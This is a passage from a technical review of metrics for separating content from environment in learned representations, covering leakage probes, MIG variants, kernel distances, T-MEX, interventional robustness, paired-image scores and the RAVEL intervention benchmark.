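*Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen et al., 2021) uses half of this table, because its method learns only a content block. The paper reports *R*² for predicting the true content and the true style from that block.

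The same approach works with more than two blocks. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Factorized Disentangled Representation Learning for Interpretable Radio Frequency Fingerprint*, identify radio transmitters by the small hardware flaws that mark their signals. The modulation, the channel and the receiver also shape each signal, so the model gives every factor its own vector. Zhang and colleagues define explicitness, modularity and compactness for whole vectors instead of single codes. They consider modularity the most important of the three and compactness the least.

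### A false alarm when classes and environments go together

Suppose half the pictures show deer and half show foxes. The forest site supplies 80% of the deer pictures, and the meadow site supplies 80% of the fox pictures. A probe can then predict the site with 80% accuracy from a content block that outputs only the species, by predicting "forest" for every deer and "meadow" for every fox. The block carries 0.28 bits of information about the site, out of a possible 1 bit.

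The block holds only the species label, but it still carries information about the site because species and site are correlated. This can be mistaken for leakage. Any block that identifies the species must carry at least 0.28 bits about the site, so a training method can push this figure to zero only by damaging the content.

Conditioning on the class removes the false alarm. The content block has the same value for every deer picture, so within that class it carries no information about the site, and the same is true of the foxes. The conditional mutual information, which averages the information within each class, is therefore zero. The table gives all the values in bits for a perfectly separated representation, whose environment block outputs only the site.

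| Block | Species | Site | Species, given the site | Site, given the species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 1 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0 |
| Environment | 0.28 | 1 | 0 | 0.72 |

With a probe, the researcher can make the same correction by sampling equal numbers of deer pictures from the two sites, and likewise for foxes. Otherwise, a probe that always predicts "forest" for deer would score 80% on deer pictures, which could be mistaken for evidence that the representation encodes the site.

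Conditioning can also reveal leakage that the simpler test misses. For example, a code could be 1 for deer in the forest and foxes in the meadow, and 0 otherwise. It equals 1 in 80% of the pictures at either site, so on its own it gives no information about the site, but among the deer it identifies the site perfectly.

The correction works only for classes that occur in more than one environment. If every wolf picture comes from the forest, those pictures can't show whether the block separates wolves from forest. A species label also leaves out much of the content. If the forest deer are older and larger, a block that records body size will predict the site even among deer. The remaining information about the site could then be leakage or unlabelled content. More labels would help distinguish the two, as would paired pictures of one scene under two conditions.

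### A mutual information gap for two blocks

Slavutsky, Beker and colleagues (2026), in *Variational Learning of Disentangled Representations*, reduce the environment half of the table to a single number. Their model, DisCoVR, has a block *z* for what all conditions share and a block *w* for what is specific to a condition. The condition, *y*, could be a site, a patient or an experimental treatment. The ordinary mutual information gap compares the two codes that reveal most about a factor, while their version compares the two blocks:

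MIG(*w*; *z*) = [*I*(*y*; *w*) − *I*(*y*; *z*)] / *H*(*y*)

They also report a ratio, which they call mutual information completeness:

MIC(*w*; *z*) = *I*(*y*; *w*) / [*I*(*y*; *w*) + *I*(*y*; *z*)]

The MIG and the ratio should both be near 1 when the information about the condition is in *w*. For the deer and foxes, however, perfect separation gives a MIG of 0.72 and a ratio of 0.78, because the species predicts the site. Conditioning every term on the species raises both to 1. The ratio also doesn't depend on the total amount of information, so an environment block with 0.01 bits about the site scores 1 if the content block has none.

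A method can score high by copying the condition label, because the encoder for *w* in DisCoVR and several competing methods receives that label as an input. Slavutsky and colleagues tested the methods on points from a rolled-up sheet, labelled by which half of the sheet they came from, with 30% of the labels flipped at random. A point's position then carries only 0.082 nats of information about its recorded label (1 nat is 1.44 bits). One competing method, HCSVAE, had about 0.64 nats in *w*, so most of that must have come from the label it was given. To avoid rewarding copying, Slavutsky and colleagues rank methods by how close their scores are to the true value instead of how high they are.

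Averages over training runs can mislead too. In another test, a rival called DIVA had an average ratio of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.40 over ten runs. Eight runs with a ratio of 1 and two with a ratio of 0 would give exactly these figures. The other averages fit the same pattern, so DIVA probably put the information in the wrong block in two of the ten runs.

### How far to trust the estimates

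Mutual information is hard to estimate for blocks with many codes, so Slavutsky and colleagues estimate it with both kNN, which uses the distances between neighbouring points, and MINE, which trains a neural network.

One of their data sets is simple enough to check the estimators against exact values. Each observation *x* is the sum of two independent standard normal numbers, *z* and *w*, and the label *y* is the sign of *w*. The sum does not determine *z*, so the ideal content block holds a random draw from the distribution of *z* given *x*. This draw still depends slightly on *w*, so even ideal blocks have some leakage. The table compares the two estimators with the exact values for these ideal blocks.

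| Quantity | Exact | kNN | MINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| *I*(*y*; *w*), in nats | 0.693 | 0.643 | 0.493 |
| *I*(*y*; *z*), in nats | 0.087 | 0.058 | 0.085 |
| Two-block MIG | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| Ratio (MIC) | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.85 |

MINE underestimates the information in *w* by 29% but gets the leakage almost right. kNN underestimates the leakage by a third, though it is close for *w*. An author who wanted a small leakage figure would prefer kNN, and readers could not tell from the output that the figure was too low.

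The MIG values in the table are calculated from the formula and the paper's estimates of mutual information. The values printed in the paper are much smaller, for example 0.066 instead of 0.84. They are consistent with dividing by about 8.9 instead of 0.69 nats, the entropy of a balanced two-way label, so the paper's calculation probably contains a mistake. Using the same divisor for every method doesn't affect their ranking, but readers can't compare the printed values with two-block MIGs from other papers.

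Slavutsky and colleagues write that the two estimators rank the methods consistently, which is mostly true. On the rolled-up sheet, however, kNN puts DisCoVR's MIG closest to that of the true representation among three comparable methods, while MINE puts DIVA's closest. MINE's estimate for the true representation was far too low, at 0.024 nats instead of 0.082, so its comparison used the wrong target. Researchers can catch such errors by running the estimator on synthetic blocks with a known amount of information and the same number of codes and samples.

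### Probing for leakage after training

A probe avoids some of these difficulties because its accuracy on new pictures is easy to interpret. To measure leakage into the content block, a researcher can proceed as follows:

1. Finish training the encoder and freeze it.
2. Split the pictures into training, validation and test sets, and keep all frames from one burst in the same set.
3. Within each class, sample equal numbers of pictures from each environment.
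4. Train several new probes to predict the environment, from a linear one to neural networks and boosted trees.
5. Choose the best probe on the validation set and report its accuracy on the test set.

Many methods include an environment classifier, and papers sometimes report its accuracy as the measure of separation. In adversarial training, the classifier tries to predict the environment from the content block, while the encoder learns to make it fail. If the classifier's accuracy drops to chance, the block may have lost its information about the environment, or the encoder may have learned to fool only this particular classifier.

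If the encoder reverses the sign of its brightness code every few hundred steps, a classifier that has just learned that high values mean a bright site will be wrong. By the time it adapts, the sign reverses again. Its average accuracy could stay near 50% throughout, even though a new probe trained on the final, frozen encoder would easily predict brightness.

Elazar and Goldberg found this kind of failure in practice in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018). They trained text encoders against an adversary to hide attributes of the writer, such as race, gender and age. Even when the adversary did no better than chance on held-out data, a new classifier trained afterwards on the same representations did substantially better than chance.

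*Disentangling Masked Autoencoders for Unsupervised Domain Generalization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trains a small domain classifier alongside its encoder, DisMAE, and uses the classifier's predictions to weight the encoder's training loss. The paper plots the probability of "sketch" that the classifier assigns to paintings, photographs and sketches. This probability converges to 0.33 for each, the same as guessing, and the paper concludes that the content representation is domain-invariant. The plot is weak evidence for that conclusion because it shows only that this two-layer classifier no longer tells the three training domains apart.

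Adversarial training can succeed, but its results need an independent check. Slavutsky and colleagues varied the weight of the adversary on the rolled-up sheet, then used kNN and MINE to estimate how much information each block held about the label. At weights of 0, 2 and 4, the content block still held about 0.05 nats, and the environment block held almost none. At a weight of 8, the environment block held the information instead, and both estimators put the leakage into the content block at 0.001 nats or less. This is good evidence that the adversary removed the information from the content block, although each block had only two codes, and information is easier to miss in larger blocks.

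The theoretical argument for DisCoVR's adversary is weaker. The classifier is usually a simple linear model and receives a reconstruction made from *z* rather than *z* itself, so its predictions give only a lower bound on the information in *z*. The argument is that controlling this bound also controls the information, but the bound can fall to zero while the information remains.

### How powerful the probe should be

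In the earlier example, where two codes differ exactly when it is winter, a linear probe would miss the season while a small neural network would find it. But a large network can reach high accuracy by memorising, so its accuracy is weak evidence of how the block represents the environment.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks to test how much of a probe's accuracy could come from memorisation. They gave each word a random label and trained the probe to predict it, which it can only do by memorising each word's label. Selectivity, the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task, shows how much of its success memorisation does not explain.

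For camera traps, a researcher could give each burst of frames a random "season" and deliberately let frames from the same burst appear in both the training and test sets. If the probe predicts the real season with 80% accuracy and the random one with 75%, most of its success could come from recognising bursts. This would be a serious concern if the real evaluation had also split bursts across the two sets.

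A powerful probe is usually the right choice for detecting leakage. If a neural network can predict the season for entirely new bursts, the content block contains information about the season, even if the function needed to extract it is complicated. A later classifier with similar capacity could use that information. Control tasks matter more for claims that a factor is explicit, or represented in a simple form, in the block.

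### Distances between environments

Some papers report a distance between the representations from two environments. The proxy A-distance is a probe's error rate on a different scale:

*d* = 2(1 − 2σ)

Here σ is the error of a classifier trained to tell the two environments apart, with equal numbers of pictures from each. Random guessing has an error of 0.5, which gives a distance of 0, and a perfect classifier gives a distance of 2. On the block that holds only the species, the classifier's error is 0.2, which gives a distance of 1.2, so this measure needs the same conditioning on class.

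Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Principled Disentanglement for Domain Generalization*, used the A-distance to evaluate DDG, a method that learns separate encoders for content and variation. They measured it using a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel, which classifies pictures by how close their representations are. They report a smaller distance between the training and test environments for DDG than for ordinary training or invariant risk minimization. This comparison is more useful than one between training environments alone because it includes the new environment. But they chose their models by accuracy on a validation set from the test environment, so that environment was not entirely unseen.

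The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how much the distribution of representations differs between two environments, without training a classifier. It uses a kernel, a function that gives a high value to similar representations and a low value to different ones. The squared MMD is the average kernel value within the first environment, plus the average within the second, minus twice the average across the two. If both environments have the same distribution, these terms cancel and the MMD is zero.

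For example, suppose a code has a mean of 0 at both sites but a standard deviation of 1 at one and 2 at the other. With the kernel exp(−*d*²/2), the average similarities are 0.58 and 0.33 within the sites and 0.41 across them, so the squared MMD is about 0.09. A linear kernel would give 0 because it compares only the means, so the choice of kernel determines which differences the MMD detects.

The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) can also handle environment records that are not categories, such as temperature or the time of day. It takes two tables of similarities between pairs of pictures, one computed from their representations and the other from their environment records, centres both tables, multiplies them cell by cell and averages the products. HSIC is high if pictures from similar environments have similar representations. If there are two environments and the similarity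 in the environment table depends only on whether two pictures come from the same environment, HSIC is a fixed multiple of the squared MMD.

Neither number means much by itself, so a researcher can again compare each one with the values from shuffled labels. Shuffling the labels only within each class also solves the problem of the deer and foxes, because it preserves the link between species and site.

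Kernel measures can miss a small but perfectly informative code. In the earlier example of a class extractor with 51 codes, the last code identified the site exactly but barely changed the distances between pictures. With the kernel exp(−*d*²/100), the squared MMD between the sites is only 0.007, about 1% of what two completely distinct groups with the same spread would give. A linear probe with enough training pictures would identify the site correctly almost every time. MMD and HSIC are therefore better used alongside a probe than in place of one.

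### T-MEX: checking which dependences should exist

Testing for information about the environment within each class is one case of a more general method. In *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?*, Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025) treat each learned block as a measurement of certain true factors. Their score, T-MEX, counts the mismatches between the dependences the researcher expects and those that statistical tests find.

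The researcher expects the content block to depend on size but not brightness, and the environment block to depend on brightness but not size. T-MEX tests whether each block is independent of each factor, given all the other factors. The results go in a table, with 1 where the test rejects independence and 0 where it doesn't. The score is the number of cells that differ from the table the researcher expected, so lower is better.

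With perfect tests, encoder A scores 0. B scores 2 because each of its codes also depends on the wrong factor. C scores 1 because its empty environment block doesn't depend on brightness. These scores stay the same if size and brightness have a correlation of 0.9, but the mean correlation coefficient changes.

*R*² can then suggest that a block contains a factor it has lost, as encoder C showed earlier. Yao and colleagues show how misleading this can be in a simulation with three related hidden factors, where the block should measure only the first. They trained model A (not the encoder A above) sufficiently but stopped training model B too early. They made model C by deliberately mixing the other two factors into model A's output. The table gives averages over 50 simulated data sets of 4,096 observations each.

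| Model | T-MEX | *R*², first factor | *R*², second factor | *R*², third factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, well trained | 0.12 | 0.998 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| B, undertrained | 1.18 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| C, deliberately mixed | 2.00 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.66 |

If *R*² is used to measure leakage, the mixed model appears to leak less than the good one. T-MEX detected both unwanted factors in model C in every data set.

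Even a correct model won't always score 0, because test results are sometimes wrong. At a significance level of 5%, each of the two dependences that should be absent will be detected by chance in up to 5% of cases. If the test detects every real dependence, the expected score is therefore at most 0.1, close to model A's 0.12. Yao and colleagues recommend correcting for multiple comparisons when many tests must use the same data set.

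T-MEX was also tested on videos from a randomized experiment on how a treatment affects grooming in groups of three ants. A model labels each frame as grooming or not, and its output should depend on the treatment only through the grooming itself. Suppose the ants groom in 20% of frames both with and without the treatment, and the model's only error is to label 5% of the treated ants' other frames as grooming. The model would be 98% accurate, but its labels would show a treatment effect of 4 percentage points when there is none.

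Yao and colleagues computed the T-MEX score for 2,400 models and compared those with at least 80% accuracy. Models that scored 1 had larger errors in the estimated treatment effect than models that scored 0 (*p* = 0.0047). This comparison is valuable because it checks the metric against a result that matters outside the representation. However, with so many models, even a modest difference can produce a *p*-value this small.

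T-MEX doesn't measure how large a leak is. A good test will detect a partial correlation of 0.02 with 100,000 pictures but usually miss one of 0.1 with 100 pictures, so a block with a much smaller leak could get the worse score. Authors should give the number of pictures and report a probe's accuracy within each class alongside T-MEX. The method also needs records of all the relevant factors. With only a species label, unlabelled content can still look like leakage.

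### Low leakage without useful content

A content block that always outputs the same number leaks no information about the environment. It passes every leakage probe, has an A-distance of 0 and, if the environment block is good, gives the best possible two-block MIG. Detecting this failure requires testing how well the content block predicts content.

Real methods can partly separate content from environment. Slavutsky and colleagues analysed 13,999 blood cells from eight lupus patients. About half of the cells had been stimulated with interferon, an immune signal. The content block should hold the cell type, and the other block should hold the effect of the stimulation. They clustered the representations and scored how well the clusters matched the labels, from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect match.

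| Method | Stimulation from content block | Cell type from content block | Stimulation from condition block |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSVAE without an adversary | 0.19 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| CSVAE with an adversary | 0.002 | 0.41 | 0.94 |
| DisCoVR | 0.002 | 0.72 | 0.91 |

The adversary removed nearly all the visible leakage from CSVAE, a rival method, but also much of the cell-type structure. DisCoVR had equally low leakage and kept the cell types apart. The fourth score, which would measure how well the condition block separates cell types, is missing, so that block might also contain cell-type information. Clusters can also miss a weak signal that a trained probe would find.

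### Factors that the environment label hides

An environment label may cover several factors, and a block can encode one of them without revealing the label. Suppose two sites each take half their pictures by day and half by night. A content block that records the time of day gives no information about the site, so it passes every test above. It still contains 1 bit of information about an environment factor that should not affect the species.

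The problem appears when a third site takes pictures only at night. A classifier that labels every night picture "new" correctly classifies all the new pictures and half the old ones, which is 75% of a balanced sample. The A-distance was 0 between the first two sites, but it is 1 between those sites and the third.

PICA, a linear method by Norman and Meir, centres the data from each of two environments and searches for directions in which both have the same variance. It gives priority to those with the most variance. If fog varies strongly but equally at both training sites, PICA may select this environmental factor as its leading "invariant" feature.

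Researchers can reduce this risk by recording finer details, such as the hour, the temperature and the camera model, and training a separate probe for each. Camera traps often store the time with the picture, so some of these labels are already available. The radio study similarly uses separate vectors for modulation, channel and receiver.

No list of labels will cover every way environments can differ, so the researcher has to measure leakage again in an environment not used for training or model selection. The old probe can't do this because it was trained only on the old environments. The researcher has to train a new probe to distinguish old pictures from new ones within each class, and check that the classes can still be identified from the content block.

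The environment block can be harder to test. Norman and Meir's autoencoder, VIAE, has a separate environment encoder for each training environment. An image from a new environment has no encoder of its own, and the choice of a substitute may change the result. The choice also affects the content block, because VIAE's content encoder takes the environment code as an input.

### What has been tried on real environmental change

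Researchers have used some of these measures on real data but have rarely checked them against an independent standard. The most direct evidence is for domain classifiers and the A-distance. In the DisMAE study, Zhang and colleagues applied their classifier to real changes of image style, but only among the training domains. In the DDG study, Zhang and colleagues compared training and test environments on image benchmarks. Neither study tested whether a lower score predicted fewer errors at a new site.

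MMD is often used as a training penalty. One of DDG's competitors minimizes it directly, so a low MMD for such a method mainly shows that training worked. A newly trained probe would be more informative.

Slavutsky and colleagues report the two-block MIG and its ratio only for synthetic data. They use clusters for the blood cells, and for photographs of faces they estimate the mutual information between the two blocks. This last measure needs no labels, but it can be zero when one block is empty.

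T-MEX has the best external validation, because Yao and colleagues compared its scores with errors in estimating a treatment effect on real videos. But the treatment there was randomized, while species and sites are usually related in camera-trap data. The study also doesn't show that a good score in one environment will hold in another.

None of these studies validated the two adapted measures, class-conditioned MIG and HSIC with shuffling within classes, on changing environments. Both make sense when each class appears in several environments, but we can't assume that any particular value is good enough. A sensible trial would add known amounts of site information to the content block of a camera-trap model and check whether each measure detects it, first at the training sites and then at new ones.

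## Metrics that change one condition and watch the representation

Most of the measures so far are based on statistical links between codes and labels in the available pictures. A more direct test is to change one factor, hold the others fixed and record which codes change.

Suppose a cloud clears while an animal stands in front of the camera, so brightness *e* rises by *d* and size *s* stays the same. Encoder A outputs (*s*, *e*), so only its second code changes. Encoder B outputs (*s* + *e*)/√2 and (*s* − *e*)/√2, so its first code rises by *d*/√2 and its second falls by the same amount. Encoder C outputs only *s*, so its code doesn't change. These results don't depend on whether large animals tend to appear in bright scenes, but the mean correlation coefficient does. Older metrics such as the BetaVAE score also control the factors, but they hold one fixed and vary the rest.

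Changing the brightness is different from selecting bright pictures. If large animals graze in bright, open fields, A's size code will be higher on average in bright pictures, even though brightness has no effect on the code. The notation do(*e* = 1) means setting the brightness to 1 without changing the other factors.

### The interventional robustness score

*Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms* (Suter, Miladinović and colleagues, 2019) builds a score on this distinction. It assumes that the factors generate the picture and that no factor causes another, but the factors may share causes, called confounders, which make them correlated. A camera site is a confounder if it affects both which animals appear and how bright the scenes are.

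The interventional robustness score (IRS) measures how far nuisance factors can move a group of codes *L* while the factors the codes should represent stay fixed. Call the fixed factors *I* and the nuisance factors *J*. The calculation has four steps:

1. Set the factors in *I* to particular values and find the mean of the codes, letting everything else vary as usual.
2. Also set the nuisance factors to particular values, find the mean again and measure the distance between the two means.
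3. Repeat this for every setting of the nuisance factors and keep the largest distance.
4. Average these largest distances over the values of *I*, weighted by how often each occurs.

In symbols, with *Z* for the codes and *g* for factor values, the result is

*D*(*L*|*I*,*J*) = E over *g*(*I*) of max over *g*(*J*) of ‖E[*Z*(*L*) | do(*g*(*I*))] − E[*Z*(*L*) | do(*g*(*I*), *g*(*J*))]‖

The score divides this by the largest distance the codes can move from their overall mean when every factor is free to change:

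IRS(*L*|*I*,*J*) = 1 − *D*(*L*|*I*,*J*) / *D*(*L*|∅, all factors)

A score of 1 means the nuisance factors never shift the mean, and a score of 0 means they shift it as far as all the factors together can.

The maximum requires factors with a limited range, so suppose size and brightness are independent and each takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often. A's size code doesn't respond to brightness, so it scores 1. Brightness alone can shift B's first code by up to 1/√2, and both factors together can shift it by up to 2/√2, so it scores 0.5. A code that encoded only brightness would score 0 as a size code.

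The score is sensitive to rare conditions because it uses a maximum. If one picture in a thousand has a brightness of −3, the worst shift in B's first code rises to 3/√2 and the largest possible shift rises to 4/√2. The score then falls from 0.5 to 0.25, while a score based on average squared shifts would hardly change.

Suter and colleagues measure disentanglement by scoring each code against every factor, treating the other factors as nuisances, and keeping the code's highest score. They tested five variational autoencoders with ten codes each on pictures of flat shapes. One code ranked in the top 18% by feature importance, the measure behind DCI, and in the top third by mutual information, but in the bottom 4% by their robustness score. It varied almost linearly with the shape's scale, but a different position or orientation could also change it a lot. The other metrics compare one code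 with one factor at a time, and they missed these effects because the effects were noisy and partly came from several factors acting together.

The score can also mislead. C's only code scores 1 even though C has lost the brightness, and the score is undefined (0/0) for a code that never changes. Noise can also score above 0. With 10,000 pictures, one for each combination of factors, and a factor with ten values, a code of pure normal noise would score about 0.15, because the largest of 1,000 random values is usually smaller than the largest of 10,000. So a null encoder is a useful control here too.

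### Season, lighting and sensor as nuisances

Suter and colleagues treat robustness to a new domain as a special case. The nuisance *J* is the factor that distinguishes the domains, and *I* contains all the others. For a camera trap, *L* would be the content block, and an ecologist would compute one score with season as the nuisance, another with lighting and a third with the camera model. A block might score 0.95 for season and 0.6 for the camera model, which would suggest that a change of camera model is riskier than a change of season. They suggest setting a minimum robustness and choosing the most accurate set of codes that meets it. The accuracy requirement also rules out a block that stays the same across seasons only because it never changes.

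Although nobody can set the season, the score can be estimated from ordinary pictures whose factors are recorded. Suppose half the pictures show deer and half show foxes, and half were taken in summer and half in winter, but 80% of the deer pictures are from summer. A plain average over the deer pictures would mostly reflect summer. To estimate the mean under do(species = deer), the method gives each winter deer picture four times the weight of a summer one, so both seasons count equally, as they do in the whole collection. In general, a picture gets less weight if its values of *I* and *J* often occur together with its values of the remaining factors.

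This estimate needs several assumptions:

- The records must include every factor that affects both the picture and the choice of conditions. If foggy days are more common in winter and nobody records fog, the score will attribute the effect of fog to the season.
- No recorded factor may cause another. Season changes an animal's coat, so an ecologist who lists both breaks this rule. One solution is to leave the coat off the list and treat it as part of the season.
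- The relevant combinations must occur. No weighting can show how an encoder responds to a winter deer if the collection has none.

The method also sorts continuous factors into bins, and the number of combinations of factor values grows quickly. Ten species, four seasons, five levels of brightness and three camera models make 600 combinations, which require 30,000 pictures at 50 per combination. Wider bins need fewer pictures but make the score less sensitive. Suter and colleagues report that estimates usually work well with one to three factors in each group.

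Even this worst-case score can miss rare failures, because it takes the maximum over recorded conditions but averages over the pictures within each one. If one winter picture in 100 has frost on the lens and moves a code by 5 units, the winter mean moves by only 0.05. Reporting the largest individual movements, or the 99th percentile, would reveal the problem.

### Scores from pairs of pictures

Sometimes a researcher knows that two pictures share the value of a factor without knowing what the value is. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) defines two properties that researchers can test with such pairs. A code is consistent with size if it stays the same whenever size stays the same, whatever else changes. It is restricted to size if changing only the size leaves all the other codes unchanged.

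They turn consistency into a score between 0 and 1:

consistency = 1 − (mean squared movement between pictures that share the factor) / (mean squared movement between random pictures)

Restrictiveness uses pairs that differ only in the chosen factor and measures, in the same way, how much the other codes change. If a representation has a content block and an environment block, consistency with content tests whether the content block contains environment information, and restrictiveness to content tests whether the environment block contains content information.

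An encoder can pass the consistency test and fail the restrictiveness test, or the reverse. Suppose the codes are *s* and *s* + *e*. The first code depends only on size, so its consistency is 1. But a change in size also changes the second code, so restrictiveness is 0.5. Shu and colleagues found examples of both failures in a public library of more than 10,000 trained models. In one model, a code determined the object's colour, but changing that code also changed the object's shape.

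Consistency and restrictiveness scores were strongly correlated across 864 models they trained on pictures of coloured solids, although the theory doesn't require this. They think the correlation has misled researchers into believing that labels for one factor are enough to disentangle it. They prove that such labels can guarantee consistency but not restrictiveness. A method trained with species labels alone may therefore leave species information in its environment block.

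*Transferring disentangled representations* (Dapueto, Noceti and Odone, 2024) proposes OMES, a score computed from pairs of pictures that differ in one known factor. For each factor and code, the score correlates the code's values in the first pictures with its values in the second. The association between code and factor is 1 minus the absolute value of this correlation. It is 0 when the code does not depend on the factor, since the code's two values are then equal, and 1 when the code holds only that factor and the factor's two values are drawn independently.

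These associations form a table with a row for each code and a column for each factor. To test modularity, OMES compares each row with an ideal row that has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. It does the same with the columns to test compactness. The score for each comparison is 1 minus the mean absolute error. OMES keeps the best match for each factor, or the average over codes, and combines the modularity and compactness scores with adjustable weights.

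The table gives the scores for the running example and for the milder mix, whose codes are 0.87*s* + 0.5*e* and 0.5*s* − 0.87*e*. IRS uses the three-valued factors above, and OMES uses equal weights and the best match.

| Encoder | IRS of the first code, brightness as nuisance | Consistency with size | Restrictiveness to size | OMES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Milder mix | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
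| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (*s*, *s* + *e*) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| C | 1 | 1 | Undefined | 0.5 |

An evenly mixed encoder scores 0.5 on all of these, so readers used to DCI or MIG, which give B 0, could easily mistake a mediocre result for a good one. OMES also penalizes faults less as the number of factors grows, because most entries in an ideal row are zeros, which are easy to match. An encoder that mixes ten factors evenly in five pairs scores 0.9, and one that copies nine factors perfectly and loses the tenth scores 0.98. Authors should therefore print the table of associations, which shows both faults.

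Dapueto and colleagues tested OMES on 5,400 existing models and found that its scores agreed closely with MIG and DCI, but only mildly with the BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores. They then trained encoders on artificial pictures with known factors and transferred them to other data sets, including photographs. They conclude that some disentanglement remains after the transfer. This would be useful for camera traps, because a simulator could supply the pairs for training and a few real pairs could test the result.

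### Where controlled pictures come from

Simulators are the easiest source of images that differ in only one condition, though they include only the effects their designers thought of. A program can draw the same deer at noon and at dusk, and dSprites, the standard dataset of flat shapes, contains every combination of its factors, about 737,000 images in all.

A camera trap also provides some pairs, since it photographs the same place from the same angle in all seasons. Its pictures without animals can show how an environment block responds to snow or dusk. The content block is harder to test, because the same deer rarely returns in the same pose. Two different cameras side by side would photograph the same animal at the same moment, so only the sensor would change, apart from a small shift in angle. An ecologist could also place a life-size model deer in front of the camera and photograph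 it throughout the day.

Even then, leaves move and clouds pass between pictures. Shu and colleagues treat this unmeasured variation as an extra nuisance factor. The consistency test stays the same, because the content code shouldn't change when leaves move either, but the restrictiveness test has to allow for changes in the codes that represent the leaves.

Laboratory equipment gives much tighter control. In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) used a light tunnel with a coloured lamp at one end, a camera at the other and two rotating polarizers between them. They set five factors (the brightness of the red, green and blue lights and the angles of the two polarizers) and photographed the result. They also built a simulator that produced very similar images from the same settings.

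One method that Gamella and colleagues tested learns from environments in which a single factor's average has shifted. They gave it 60,000 images, 10,000 from each of six environments. Averaged over five runs, its mean correlation coefficient was 0.89 on the simulated images and 0.29 on the real ones. An ordinary supervised model could recover the settings from the real images, so they did contain the necessary information. Gamella and colleagues attribute the drop to noise in the lamp and camera, which the simulator left out. A good score on simulated images is therefore weak evidence about performance on photographs, even when the two look alike.

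The tunnel is also a limited test because the researchers chose how its factors depend on one another. It tests how well methods work with real image formation, but not with naturally occurring dependences. They add that failure in such a simple system is informative, but a method that succeeds there may still fail elsewhere.

### When two conditions change together

Many natural pairs change more than one factor. From summer to winter, snow appears and the days get darker. If a code changes between the two seasons, we can't tell from the pair whether the code responds to snow, darkness or both.

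The changes can also cancel. Suppose snow cover rises by 1 unit from summer to winter, brightness falls by 1, and a code in the content block holds the sum of the two. The code has the same value in both seasons, so it looks robust. But on a dark day without snow, it falls by 1. Adding more pairs of the same kind would never reveal this.

Pairs with different combinations of changes can help. Suppose the pairs in one collection differ in snow and brightness, and those in another differ in snow and camera model. Shu and colleagues prove that if an encoder passes the restrictiveness test on both collections, it also passes for snow, the only factor they share. The result concerns changes in snow with every other factor fixed, so the data must include some of those changes. In the example, a few winter pictures taken under bright lamps would be enough to expose the faulty code.

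Some factors can't change separately. Joshi and colleagues give the example of an electrical circuit, where current and resistance together determine voltage, so no experiment can change the voltage and hold the other two fixed. The researcher has to treat such linked factors as a group. A group is often sufficient for a claim about content and environment, because the content block shouldn't respond to any part of the winter. The group must still change in more than one way, or the cancelling code will pass the test.

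### Changing the representation and watching the output

A code can change a lot without affecting the model's output, because the readout may not use it. To find out what a code does, a researcher has to change the code itself and look at the output. Kumar and colleagues did something similar with the weights of their image-generating networks.

Much of this work uses language models. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether researchers can change one fact about an entity in a model's internal representation without changing others. The data cover cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with four to six attributes, such as a city's country, language and continent.

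Suppose researchers want to test whether a method has found the part of a model's internal activity that represents a city's continent. They give the model a sentence about Tokyo and record that part's value. They then give it "Paris is in the continent of" and replace the value for Paris with the one for Tokyo. The model should answer "Asia". If they make the same replacement while the model completes a sentence about the language people speak in Paris, it should still answer "French".

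The cause score is the share of cases in which the targeted attribute changes to the new value. The isolation score is the share of cases in which each other attribute stays the same, averaged over those attributes. The overall score is the mean of the two. Huang and colleagues generally use only questions that the model answers correctly before the change.

They tested several methods on Llama 2 7B, a language model from 2023. The table gives the methods' overall scores on entities and question wordings that were not in the training data.

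| Method of finding the attribute | New entities | New wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole representation | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Principal component analysis | 39.5% | 39.1% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Adversarial linear probe | 48.8% | 50.9% |
| Distributed alignment search (DAS) | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1% | 65.6% |

A sparse autoencoder rewrites the model's activity as a longer list of features, most of which are zero for any given input. DAS trains on replacements like the one for Tokyo to learn which directions in the activity to replace. The multi-task version also trains those directions so that replacing them doesn't change the other attributes.

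An edit that does nothing would have a cause score of about 0% and an isolation score of about 100%, for an overall score of about 50%. The sparse autoencoder's overall score is lower than this, and the probe's is about the same. Papers that use this benchmark should therefore report cause and isolation separately. Replacing a larger part of the representation usually raises the cause score and lowers the isolation score.

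All the supervised methods had trouble separating some attributes, especially country from language and latitude from longitude, but language and continent could be separated. The isolation score counts it as an error when changing a city's country also changes its language, which is debatable. If Paris were in Japan, its residents might well speak Japanese, so a model that changes both answers may be reasoning sensibly.

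The same test would work for a camera-trap model. A researcher could replace the environment block in a summer picture's representation with one from a winter picture, then check that the predicted season changes but the predicted species does not. If the model has a decoder, the researcher could also decode the altered representation and look at the picture.

### Probes and interventions on the same features

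Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, measured the same features both ways. They generated 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences labelled for four concepts: voice (active or passive), tense, sentiment and domain (such as news or science). They controlled how strongly certain values, such as positive sentiment and the science domain, were correlated in the training data. They trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on the activations of two small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

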